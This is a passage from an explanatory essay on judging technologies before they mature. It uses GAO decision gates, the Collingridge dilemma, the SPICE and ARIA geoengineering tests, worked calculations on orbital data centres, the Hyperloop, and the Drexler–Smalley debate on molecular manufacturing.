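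The first gate includes a question about manufacturing, long before anyone can answer it properly. 3M had good reason to ask early, since its officials told GAO that high manufacturing costs were a major reason product teams rejected technologies. 3M and Motorola also required a product team to commit to a technology before the final gate. Without that commitment, the laboratory either stopped work or tried to prove the technology's value another way. Motorola, for instance, had a fund for extra prototypes. Its managers reviewed those projects every quarter and quickly ended the ones that made too little progress.

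For weapons programmes, GAO recommends a simpler sequence of three "knowledge points":

1. **Technology.** When product development starts, the critical technologies work in realistic conditions, and the customer's requirements match the available time and money.
2. **Design.** By the critical design review, the design is stable. GAO's usual measure is that engineers have finished at least 90% of the drawings.
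3. **Manufacturing.** When production starts, the maker can build the product consistently, within its cost and quality targets.

Each knowledge point comes just before a jump in spending. In 2006 the Pentagon planned to spend about $13 billion on developing technologies and about $58 billion on turning them into products. But when GAO reviewed 52 major weapons programmes that year, 90% had started product development with immature technologies. More than half still had immature technologies at the design review, and a third still had them when production began.

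Development costs grew by an average of 34.9% in programmes that started with immature technologies and 4.8% in those that started with mature ones. But if 90% of the 52 programmes started with immature technologies, the lower figure comes from only about five. Those five may also have been less ambitious, which would have limited their cost growth anyway.

A gate that everything passes is useless as a screen, because 1 − *p* in the ordering rule is zero and the cost per rejection is infinite. GAO attributes the Pentagon's weak gates largely to incentives. Companies lose sales if a product is late, while a military programme manager competes for money by making optimistic promises. GAO therefore warned that copying the companies' procedures might not improve results unless the incentives changed too.

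None of the three knowledge points covers harm to outsiders. Adding a fourth that does would not be simple, because it is hard to say when an assessor could know enough about a technology's side effects to pass or fail it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

CFCs illustrate a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harmful effects to justify controlling it, but by the time those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

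An early study of side effects is cheap but stops few proposals, because there is little evidence against them yet. A later study would stop more, but by then factories, jobs and customers depend on the technology. Impact scenarios, the diagrams of consequences that Jones drew for MITRE, can improve the early study, but only if somebody thinks of the right chain of events.

Collingridge's answer to the difficulty of controlling technology was to prefer technologies that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. An assessor can check for all four signs at the start, without having to predict side effects.

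Flexibility costs money because small units give up economies of scale. Suppose one large plant costs $1 billion, while 100 small ones with the same total output cost $12 million each, or $1.2 billion. If there is a serious fault, the owners discover it either after building the large plant, losing $1 billion, or after building five small ones, losing $60 million. The small plants have the lower expected cost if the chance of such a fault is above about 18%.

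Other replies question how sharp the dilemma is. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, takes up Liebert and Schmidt's argument that people do not control technologies through single decisions based on particular knowledge. If so, there is no single moment for an assessor to miss. Stilgoe favours rules that people can revise as they learn, which is close to what Collingridge wanted. Supporters of "responsible innovation" add that researchers should consult the public while a design can still change. Genus and Stirling note the common criticism that the important commitments are made outside such consultations, often before them.

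It may also be enough to regulate a technology once it is in use. The Soft Machines blog post *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* gives an example from the internet economy in which regulators stepped in only after a business had appeared, and argues that failing to innovate can be irresponsible too. Late regulation works best when the harm ends soon after the activity does, so it works badly for a long-lived gas like CFC-12. An assessor can often estimate how long a harm would last before knowing how likely it is.

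Collingridge's remedy was to have opposing interest groups share power, each with a veto. A proposal would then need every group's approval, so even sound proposals could often fail. If ten groups decide independently and each approves 95% of sound proposals, only about 60% pass (0.95¹⁰). Genus and Stirling also point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected.

### SPICE: a gate for a field test

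A British research project put some of these ideas into practice in 2011. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth. According to Stilgoe, its engineers planned to test a delivery system by floating a tethered balloon one kilometre up and pumping a few dozen litres of water through a hose. The water would have evaporated before it reached the ground. A full-scale version would have released particles at about 20 kilometres.

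The project had already passed an ethical review, and almost everyone agreed that the physical risk was negligible. The public research councils that paid for SPICE nevertheless put a gate in front of the test. An outside panel of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member of a civil society group and two social scientists judged it on five criteria. Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, gives the results:

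| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders | Passed pending |
| The team has described possible future uses and their impacts, and has a way to review them as information emerges | Passed pending |
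| The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think of those uses and impacts | Passed pending |

The researchers called off the test themselves before the balloon flew, citing concerns about intellectual property and the lack of rules for geoengineering. The panel had not rejected it.

The test needed no panel if judged only by what it would have released. The reason to have one is that a field test can help to make a controversial technology seem normal, whatever it releases. Macnaghten concluded that it was hard to separate decisions about research from decisions about use, and that talk of physical risk could be misleading. Almost all the members of the public who discussed the project were willing to let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the particles.

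If every test has to wait for knowledge that only tests can provide, nobody will learn anything. A participant in one of Macnaghten's later discussion groups said of the technology, "you can't totally know until you do it". The SPICE criteria largely avoid this problem. To meet them, the team had only to describe the possible effects of cooling the planet and arrange to review them, which people can do at the start of a project without predicting what will happen. The timing was weaker because the councils imposed the gate after the project had started and had to invent the roles as they went along.

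### Outdoor climate experiments in 2025 and 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) designed its £56.8 million programme on climate cooling to fund outdoor tests only after a separate approval. Before then, the programme pays for early design work and public consultation. The research team must first obtain its permits and publish an environmental impact assessment. ARIA and an independent committee then examine the plans and the consultation, and publish the committee's recommendation and ARIA's decision.

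The committee, formed in late 2024, is only advisory. ARIA (2025) states that its chief executive makes the final decision. The committee can recommend against funding unless the team changes its plans, and can criticise a decision in public. A funder may still find it awkward to overrule published advice.

In 2026, ARIA said in response to a request for information that it had completed assessments for only one outdoor experiment. SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments* explains that the researchers would pump seawater from beneath Arctic sea ice onto a small patch of its surface, to see whether this thickens the ice and slows its melting. They would fit a strainer to keep fish out of the pump. The documents ARIA has published include the committee's recommendation of 9 December 2025, the chief executive's decision nine days later, and a screening report and a research licence from two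 bodies in Nunavut, the Canadian territory where the experiment would take place. One case is too few to show whether ARIA's assessment process would stop an experiment that its funder wanted.

The arrangements improve on SPICE because local institutions had a say and the agency dealt with intellectual property in advance. ARIA's Oversight Committee praised the agency for writing a separate intellectual property policy for this programme. The committee also acknowledged that governance of small outdoor experiments was still at an early stage.

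An approval process of this kind is not designed to establish whether a method could ever work on a useful scale. *First experiment to thicken Arctic ice with seawater shows promise* (Pare, 2026) reported in July that a first scientific field test of ice thickening had given encouraging results, but that it was very uncertain whether the method could scale. By a rough estimate, spreading one metre of seawater over a million square kilometres in a 150-day winter would mean pumping about 77,000 cubic metres a second, more than a third of the flow of the Amazon. At 10 litres a second each, that would take nearly eight million pumps. Only a field test can show how real ice responds, but a funder can estimate the size of the industry the method would need before paying for the test.

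No one has settled who would decide about actual use, either. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties negotiating over reflective particles in the stratosphere. None produced an agreement on how to govern the particles. The line between research and deployment, which had also troubled the SPICE panel, was unclear, and players representing states exploited this to protect their own experiments.

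## Do the questions hold up against a heavily promoted proposal?

ARIA could withhold money from a research team until it had seen the team's plans. Assessors have much less power over a proposal whose rich and famous backers don't need funding from them. Data centres in orbit are the most prominent current example. A satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the boundary between day and night, gets almost continuous sunlight, so its computers would need no grid connection. They would also need no land or cooling water.

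SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, allowed it to launch up to a million computing satellites, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX calls them Starmind. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to launch 51,600, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Google is testing its own AI chips in orbit under the name Project Suncatcher.

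The best argument for putting data centres in orbit is speed. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, cites projections that US data centres will need 17 to 46 gigawatts more power on average in 2028 than in 2023. Utilities may be unable to build and connect that much in time, whereas a satellite carries its own power supply.

### Can a satellite shed the heat?

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Space has no air or water to carry the heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel with both sides exposed sheds

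*P* = 2*εσAT*⁴

where *A* is the panel's area, *T* its temperature in kelvin, *ε* its emissivity (how well it radiates compared with a perfect radiator) and *σ* a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. At 300 K and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre sheds about 830 watts, so one gigawatt needs 1.2 square kilometres. Because the temperature enters to the fourth power, a hotter panel can be much smaller:

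| Panel temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Panel area for 1 GW, ideal | Panel area for 1 GW of computing, with allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 827 W | 1.2 km² | 3.1 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,532 W | 0.65 km² | 1.25 km² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 1,913 W | 0.52 km² | 0.94 km² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,613 W | 0.38 km² | 0.65 km² |

The last column uses the allowances in Turyshev's main example, which is for 350 K. Pumps and other equipment add 25% to the heat, other objects block 15% of the panel's view of space, and each square metre of surface absorbs 150 watts from the Sun, the Earth and the satellite itself.

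The main dispute is over temperature. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that AI chips are designed to run at 370 K. But heat flows only from hotter to cooler objects, so a radiator at 370 K needs chips that are hotter still. Turyshev points out that 350 K is already 77 °C before counting the temperature drops between chip and radiator, and that fast processors generally have to stay well below the temperature that would destroy them.

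Even so, the radiator would be smaller than the solar array. A gigawatt of computing needs 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels by van Berkel's figures and 5.6 by Turyshev's. The heat is manageable because a black panel facing the Sun absorbs up to 1,361 watts per square metre and radiates from both sides, so it settles at (1,361/2*σ*)^¼, or about 331 K. Passing some of that energy through a chip first doesn't change the temperature. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite of this kind, with chips and radiator spread over the same area as the solar cells.

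Google concluded that orbital computing is "not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers", as Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) reported. The company is right about the physics. Cooling is possible in a vacuum, despite what some critics say, and an assessor should pass the proposal on the physics question.

### What has flown?

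In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, a chip made for ordinary data centres, into orbit. It later ran Google's language model Gemma on the chip and trained a very small model on Shakespeare. Google's own prototype followed on 1 October 2026 with four TPUs, the company's AI chips, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). Four weeks later the prototype sent back its first answer, a haiku about being in orbit.

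The satellite can generate only about one kilowatt, roughly what a small electric heater uses, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026). It can run one chip at a time and has to pause after about 20 minutes. The Chinese report attributes the pauses to heat, while Slashdot's summary of TechCrunch's coverage, *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026), attributes them to the power supply. An assessor would need to know which is correct, because a shortage of power only means that the satellite is small, while a shortage of cooling would concern the hardest part of the design.

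A commercial satellite might run at 100 kilowatts for five years. That is 100 times the prototype's power and about 130,000 times the length of one prototype run.

These flights still show that ordinary data-centre chips can survive a launch and work in orbit for at least a few weeks. Van Berkel adds that Google fired protons at a TPU to simulate radiation in orbit and judged that, with shielding, the chip could tolerate a five-year dose. Being able to use ordinary chips affects cost, because radiation-hardened chips are several generations behind.

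Although the chips ran in space, the technology has not reached TRL 7, because that level requires a prototype of the whole system and a chip that stops after 20 minutes is not a prototype data centre. Google had planned two satellites by early 2027, partly to test laser links between them, which a single satellite cannot do. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Google has since booked a rocket for further Suncatcher satellites.

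### Would it cost less than computing on the ground?

Musk assumes a million tonnes of satellites a year, with each tonne supplying 100 kilowatts of computing, or 10 kg per kilowatt. He says this would add 100 gigawatts annually "with no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". By van Berkel's figures, SpaceX's V3 internet satellite has a mass of about 20 kg per kilowatt of solar power, without a data centre's computers on board. Turyshev expects 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. Even at the best end of the performance ranges he considers, the solar arrays and radiators alone come to about 10 kg per kilowatt, which leaves nothing for the computers or the structure.

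The cost of launching one gigawatt depends on this mass and on the price of a launch:

| Mass per kilowatt | Basis | Launch at $200/kg | Launch at $3,400/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | Musk's claim | $2 billion | $34 billion |
| 20 kg | V3 internet satellite | $4 billion | $68 billion |
| 40 kg | Turyshev's worked example | $8 billion | $136 billion |

For comparison, van Berkel puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground at $35–60 billion, including its computers. The higher launch price is roughly what a customer now pays for SpaceX's Falcon 9. The lower one is a forecast. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's paper on Suncatcher, extrapolates from a learning curve and predicts launches at or below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. That became more plausible in November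 2026, when SpaceX caught its much larger Starship after an orbital flight (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). Reusing a rocket lowers the cost per flight, but one catch isn't enough to tell what the price will be.

The satellites also cost money to build. Suppose that construction costs $1,000 per kilogram and launch $200. The total is then $24,000 per kilowatt if the satellite weighs 20 kg per kilowatt, and $48,000 if it weighs 40 kg. Turyshev puts the cost of the buildings, power and cooling that a satellite would replace at $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt. With launches this cheap, the proposal could therefore compete at 20 kg per kilowatt, but not at 40.

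Free sunlight would do little to change this. Van Berkel estimates that energy for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $0.6 billion a year. Avoiding that cost over a satellite's five-year life would save about $3 billion, or $3,000 per kilowatt.

Accounting for repairs makes the comparison worse for orbit. On the ground, a technician can replace a failed chip, and the building lasts for decades. Turyshev assumes that nobody repairs the satellites, so a failed one is discarded whole. If 10% of them fail each year, the cost of the computing they deliver over five years rises by 27%, and if 20% fail, it rises by 58%.

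The planned numbers are also enormous. A million satellites that each last five years need 200,000 replacements a year, or almost 550 a day. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation in orbit, has a little over 10,000 satellites. If each satellite supplies 100 kilowatts, a million of them supply 100 gigawatts, so adding 100 gigawatts every year would use up the whole licence in the first year.

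Costs also depend on the kind of computing. Running a finished model to answer users' questions suits satellites fairly well, because one satellite may be able to do the job alone. Training a large model is much harder, since thousands of machines have to keep combining their results. Van Berkel considers 8,000 racks of computers that train a trillion-parameter model at 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. They do about 500,000 operations for every byte that crosses from one half of the network to the other, so 4,000 terabytes have to cross every second.

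A network on the ground can carry 28,800. A cube of 8,000 satellites with Starlink's laser links could carry about 10, which limits training to 0.25% of the speed. Google proposes links 100 times faster, which by the same arithmetic would allow 25%, before counting the delays as data pass from satellite to satellite. Van Berkel calls his model crude, but with present-day lasers the gap is too large for a moderate error to explain.

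Both independent studies allow for a smaller business. Van Berkel finds answering users' questions promising, and Turyshev thinks processing satellite images in orbit is credible because it avoids sending all the raw data to the ground. Neither market alone would justify a million satellites.

### Debris, astronomy and pollution

As with CFCs, the harm depends on the scale. If 1% of a million satellites failed and could no longer steer, that would be 10,000 of them, about as many as Starlink's whole fleet. The satellites would be 70–75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Thin air drags down a dead satellite near 500 kilometres within years, but one near 1,000 could stay up for decades or centuries. Each collision would create fragments that could hit other satellites. SpaceX can reply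 that it already steers thousands of satellites around one another, though it has never done so with a million.

Astronomers expect serious damage to their work. A satellite that sheds 100 kilowatts of heat shines in the infrared. The radio telescope LOFAR has also detected unintended radio emissions from Starlink satellites. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's approval.

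Old satellites burn up as they re-enter the atmosphere and leave particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation of 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year. In the simulation, the particles changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C, which weakened the Antarctic ozone hole. That effect might be welcome, but it shows that 10,000 tonnes a year is enough to alter the atmosphere. If a million two-tonne satellites were replaced every five years, 400,000 tonnes would re-enter each year.

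A data centre in orbit would emit much less carbon dioxide than one on the ground powered by gas, by this estimate. A Starship launch burns very roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane, producing about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 40 kg per kilowatt, one gigawatt takes 200 launches of 200 tonnes each, which would emit 0.6 million tonnes in total. A gas-fired power station supplying a gigawatt for five years would emit about 17.5 million tonnes. The comparison leaves out satellite manufacturing and the soot that rockets deposit high in the atmosphere, and the advantage largely disappears if the data centre on the ground uses solar or nuclear power.

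The FCC did not weigh any of these effects on the environment or astronomy, because it ruled them outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers had asked it to consider them because no other licensing agency does.

### How promotion weakens the questions

Researchers who study expectations in technology argue that a promise can change the future by attracting money, staff and competitors. The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described how a promise that enough people accept turns into a requirement. In Starmind's case the requirement is literal, because its licence obliges SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from hoarding frequencies, but SpaceX is now obliged to build a million satellites although no one has shown that one can run continuously at full power.

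Some promises come true because people act on them. For decades, chipmakers planned around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and their planning helped make it true. An assessor therefore can't dismiss a proposal just because people are promoting it. The danger is that promotion changes what the assessor gets to examine.

**The claim can change when someone tests it.** Musk estimated that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. In a May 2026 filing to the US financial regulator, where misleading investors has legal consequences, SpaceX wrote that the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Supporters can also switch between proposing orbital computing for training models, for running them and for processing satellite images. Each proposal is worth considering,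 but evidence for one doesn't support the others, so the assessment should start again if the claim changes.

**A demonstration can replace a measurement.** The haiku from Google's satellite was good publicity, but a laptop can write one too, and the text doesn't show how much power the chip used, how hot it became or how many errors radiation caused. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called it the first AI response from a "data center class TPU in orbit". That is accurate only because it specifies a TPU, since Starcloud had run a Google model on an Nvidia chip in orbit the year before.

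**Companies can keep the decisive data secret.** Van Berkel had to judge the size of Starlink's radiators from pictures, and they looked two to three times smaller than his formula required. His possible explanations included lower power than he had assumed, batteries that store some of the power, and finned surfaces. A few numbers from SpaceX would settle the matter. Google has been more open and has published its design and radiation tests.

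**The people best able to judge may depend on the promoter.** *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Nvidia worked with SpaceX to redesign its latest computing platform for space. Nvidia has also invested in Starcloud. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015 and used a SpaceX rocket for its prototype. Both companies' engineers may still be right, but their support is not independent of SpaceX's. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern among people who worked on missile guidance. The specialists who produced the measurements knew the weaknesses in them, while people committed to the technology but further from the laboratory were the most confident. An assessor should therefore try to speak to the specialists.

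**People can accept famous backers in place of evidence.** Jewett (2026) reports in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* that Starcloud's valuation more than doubled in five months to $2.3 billion. But a valuation reflects what investors expect, and they can be wrong, as they were about Theranos. The number of companies in a field is also weak evidence. Smith cites a list of nine that plan orbital data centres, but some may have joined because the others did. The FCC's approval is also easy to misread as evidence, but it concerns radio frequencies and orbits, not whether the satellites will work or make money.

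### The hype cycle

People often describe such enthusiasm with the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner has used since 1995. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb to a plateau as the technology becomes useful. Gartner places technologies on the curve every year and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau.

The curve has serious faults as a forecasting tool. Its vertical axis has no unit, so two analysts can put the same technology in different places and no one can show that either is wrong. The curve also assumes that the technology survives. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts since 2000, which covered more than 200 technologies. He found that only a handful had moved along the curve roughly as drawn, and many had disappeared after a single year. The Economist estimated in 2024 that about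 a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

The hype cycle is still a useful warning against buying something because everyone is talking about it. But promoters can also use it to defend a failing proposal, by presenting a collapse in confidence as a normal stage on the way to success. If orbital data centres lose their investors in 2028, nobody will be able to tell from the curve whether to expect a recovery.

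### How the Hyperloop ended

In 2013 Musk published his Hyperloop design, in which capsules would carry passengers through a near-airless tube from Los Angeles to San Francisco in 35 minutes, at up to 1,220 km/h. He estimated the cost at about $6 billion and left others to build it. The design broke no law of physics, but Brooks objected in 2018 that too many new parts would have to work together.

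Readers could have checked part of the scale question in 2013 using Musk's own figures. Capsules holding 28 people and leaving every two minutes would carry 840 passengers an hour in each direction. With a capsule every 30 seconds, the most frequent service in the design, they would carry 3,360, while a busy high-speed railway can carry more than 10,000.

Hyperloop One, the best-funded developer, raised more than $450 million and built a 500-metre test tube in Nevada. An empty capsule reached 387 km/h there in 2017. In November 2020 two employees rode in one at 172 km/h, to wide publicity. The tube was far too short to test the main claim with people on board. At half the acceleration of gravity, about the most the 2013 design allowed, a capsule that speeds up for 250 metres and brakes for 250 reaches

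√(2 × 4.9 × 250) ≈ 49 m/s, or about 178 km/h.

The passengers had therefore gone about as fast as the tube allowed. The capsule would have needed 12 kilometres just to reach its design speed, at which it would have had 50 times as much kinetic energy.

In early 2022 Hyperloop One dismissed about half its staff and switched from passengers to freight. It closed at the end of 2023 without a contract to build a working line. Arrivo, started by one of Hyperloop One's founders, had already closed in 2018. Other developers carried on, and the Dutch company Hardt opened a 420-metre test tube in 2024. Nobody has proved the technology impossible, but Brooks was right to advise against plans that depended on it arriving soon.

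Orbital data centres have one large advantage over the Hyperloop. A company can launch one satellite, learn from it and sell its computing time, while a tube between two cities is useless until it is complete. SpaceX already makes satellites in large numbers, too. These are good reasons to give the proposal better odds than the Hyperloop, but not to accept the promised scale or date.

### Pass marks, outside measurement and reference classes

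The simplest way to guard against a changing claim is to write down what counts as success before the test. In 2004, for example, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose self-driving vehicle finished a desert course of about 230 kilometres fastest within a time limit. No vehicle finished, and the best covered about 12 kilometres. The following year, five vehicles completed a similar course. Both results were clear, and research continued after the first failure.

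Orbital computing badly needs such marks. *When to compute in space* (2025) complained that earlier work had not identified the measurements needed to decide when orbit beats the ground. An investor or regulator could set them along these lines, with illustrative thresholds based on the calculations above:

| Subject | Pass mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous operation | 90 days at full design power | Complete logs of power, temperature and errors |
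| Mass | At most 20 kg per kilowatt of computing | Weight before launch and power measured in orbit |
| Cost | At most $25,000 per kilowatt for construction and launch | Audited accounts and signed launch contracts |
| Survival | 90% of computing capacity left after two years | Records for every satellite launched, including failures |
| Re-entry | A published study of the full planned tonnage | Independent review before the first 1,000 launches |

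A promoter may object that a fixed mark could reject a design that is improving quickly. The remedy is to schedule a new test, as DARPA did, and keep the mark unchanged until then. People can also set the mark badly. For example, a limit on mass per kilowatt is a poor test of a satellite that processes images, because the satellite's value comes from the data it doesn't have to send.

Outsiders should then take the measurements. For a satellite, a customer could send a computing task of its choice to a machine picked at random, time the result and check it against the same task run on the ground. Such a test reveals no trade secrets. Astronomers might also be able to use a satellite's infrared glow to estimate how much heat it sheds, without the owner's help. The investor or regulator should pay for the work and publish the results whatever they are, since an assessor who depends on the promoter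 for future work has a reason to be lenient.

The third remedy is to replace the promoter's forecast with the results of similar past projects, known as a reference class, adjusted only for differences supported by evidence. Large communications constellations are an obvious class for Starmind. Iridium, Globalstar and ICO all went bankrupt between 1999 and 2002. Teledesic, which Bill Gates backed, stopped work in 2002, and OneWeb went bankrupt in 2020. Iridium, Globalstar and OneWeb served customers after restructuring, so their technology worked even though the original investors lost heavily. The major exception is Starlink, which SpaceX owns.

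An assessor should judge promised dates separately, by comparing them with how similar promises turned out. In 2011 SpaceX announced a first flight of its Falcon Heavy rocket for 2013, but the rocket didn't fly until 2018. In 2019 Musk hoped that Starship would reach orbit within six months, but it took years. Both rockets eventually flew, which suggests that an assessor should take SpaceX's engineering seriously but give its dates much less weight.

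A weakness of this method is that people can disagree about which class a proposal belongs to. Starmind looks like a poor bet when compared with other communications constellations, but fairly likely to work, though late, when compared with SpaceX's other projects. An assessor should therefore name the class before looking up the results, and report both forecasts if two classes seem equally reasonable.

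## How can a technology be judged before any of it can be built?

SpaceX can launch one computing satellite, measure how it performs and then decide whether to launch more. This isn't possible with a speculative proposal, because nobody can yet build or test any part of it.

Only the physics question keeps its usual evidence, because an assessor can calculate a limit without having a machine. For the other three questions, assessors have to use substitutes:

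| Question | Usual evidence | Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a prototype work? | Test records | Design calculations, and similar things in nature | The calculations may leave out whatever would make the machine fail |
| Can industry make it? | A production record | A list of the steps and tools still missing | Nobody knows what an untried step will cost |
| What else will it do? | Studies of use, exposure and waste | Scenarios, and experiments on harmless related materials | People can mistake a scenario for a forecast |

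Assessors also need to agree on what "possible" means. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a broad and a restrictive sense. In the broad sense, a design is possible if it breaks no known law of physics or chemistry and someone with the right tools could build it. The restrictive sense also requires those tools to be foreseeable extensions of present technology. Many arguments about speculative technology go wrong because people use different senses of the word.

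### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer Eric Drexler developed a method for finding out what is possible in the broad sense, which he calls exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him as saying that it resembles conceptual design, the first phase of ordinary engineering, but has a different purpose. A company makes a conceptual design because it wants to build something. An exploratory engineer wants to know what people could build if they had better tools, and so follows different rules:

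1. Use only well-established physics.
2. Choose designs simple enough to analyse, even if cleverer ones might perform better.
3. Allow a wide safety margin wherever a quantity is uncertain.
4. Ignore cost, and assume manufacturing tools that do not exist yet.

If the analysis is right, its result is a lower bound on what future technology could achieve. Drexler bases this approach on the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer who worked out how rockets could reach space decades before anyone could build one. The physics was known, and only the means of making large aerospace vehicles was missing.

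Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler's description of his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". The method is "timeless" in that it gives no date or price for a technology. Drexler says it can answer only a "limited but illuminating range of questions".

A sound design may also never matter commercially. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator, Difference Engine No. 2, in the 1840s but never built it. The Science Museum in London completed the calculating section in 1991, using tolerances that Victorian engineers could have achieved. It worked, but electronic computers had already made it obsolete.

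The value of a wide margin is easiest to see in a calculation. Suppose a tiny arm has to place a molecule on a surface, and the wrong reaction happens if the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off, about two thirds of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Heat makes the tip wobble by a typical distance of

*σ* = √(*k*B*T*/*s*)

where *k*B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K), *T* the temperature in kelvin and *s* the arm's stiffness. At 300 K, and counting the wobble in one direction only, the results are:

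| Stiffness | Typical wobble | Chance of a miss | Chance that a part made in a million steps has no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 1 in 2,000 | Almost none |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 1 in 1.1 million | About 41% |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 1 in 270 billion | Over 99.99% |

An engineer who knows the stiffness only to within a factor of two should therefore design for 20 N/m or more, even if 10 N/m might be enough. But the calculation covers only errors caused by heat. The molecule might still react with the tip instead of the surface, and more stiffness would not prevent that. An exploratory design therefore depends on how completely its designers have listed the ways it could fail, and they can't check that list by running a machine that can't yet be built.

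### Drexler, Smalley and molecular manufacturing

Drexler used this method to argue for molecular manufacturing (building products atom by atom). He introduced the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists ordinarily mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that it bonded only there. According to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, the machines would work in a vacuum and could build dense networks of strong bonds, unlike the weaker structures of living things. Living cells already use molecular machines to build proteins from genetic instructions, so programmed assembly of molecules is possible in at least one form.

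Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, became the idea's best-known critic. In Scientific American in 2001, he first argued that a single machine would be too slow. If it placed a billion atoms a second, it would take 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ atoms, which might make about 30 grams of product. To finish in an hour, a manufacturer would need about 170 billion machines. The idea therefore depends on machines that can copy themselves. Starting from one machine, 38 doublings would supply enough.

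Smalley then argued that such machines could not work, for two reasons:

- **Fat fingers:** controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and there isn't room for that many manipulators, which are themselves made of atoms.
- **Sticky fingers:** some atoms would stick to the manipulator and refuse to let go.

Drexler and several colleagues replied that their designs had no such fingers. Like enzymes, which speed up reactions in cells, their machines wouldn't grip every atom separately. They would hold one reactive molecule and rely on ordinary chemical forces for the rest.

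Drexler and Smalley argued directly in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Without enzymes, he thought, pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that his proposals used neither enzymes nor water, and that Smalley was attacking a design nobody had proposed.

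Smalley's objections are strong against a machine that could build anything, but much weaker against one that makes a few stiff materials with a small set of carefully chosen reactions. Drexler only needed to show that the second kind was possible. In 2003 researchers at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, so a tool's "fingers" are not always too sticky to release an atom. But moving one atom under a microscope is far simpler than running a factory, and Drexler had not specified every reaction that his machines would need.

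Congress asked the US National Research Council to examine the question. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council's committee accepted that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the systems' range of reactions, speed, error rate or energy efficiency, or which line of research was most likely to lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory.

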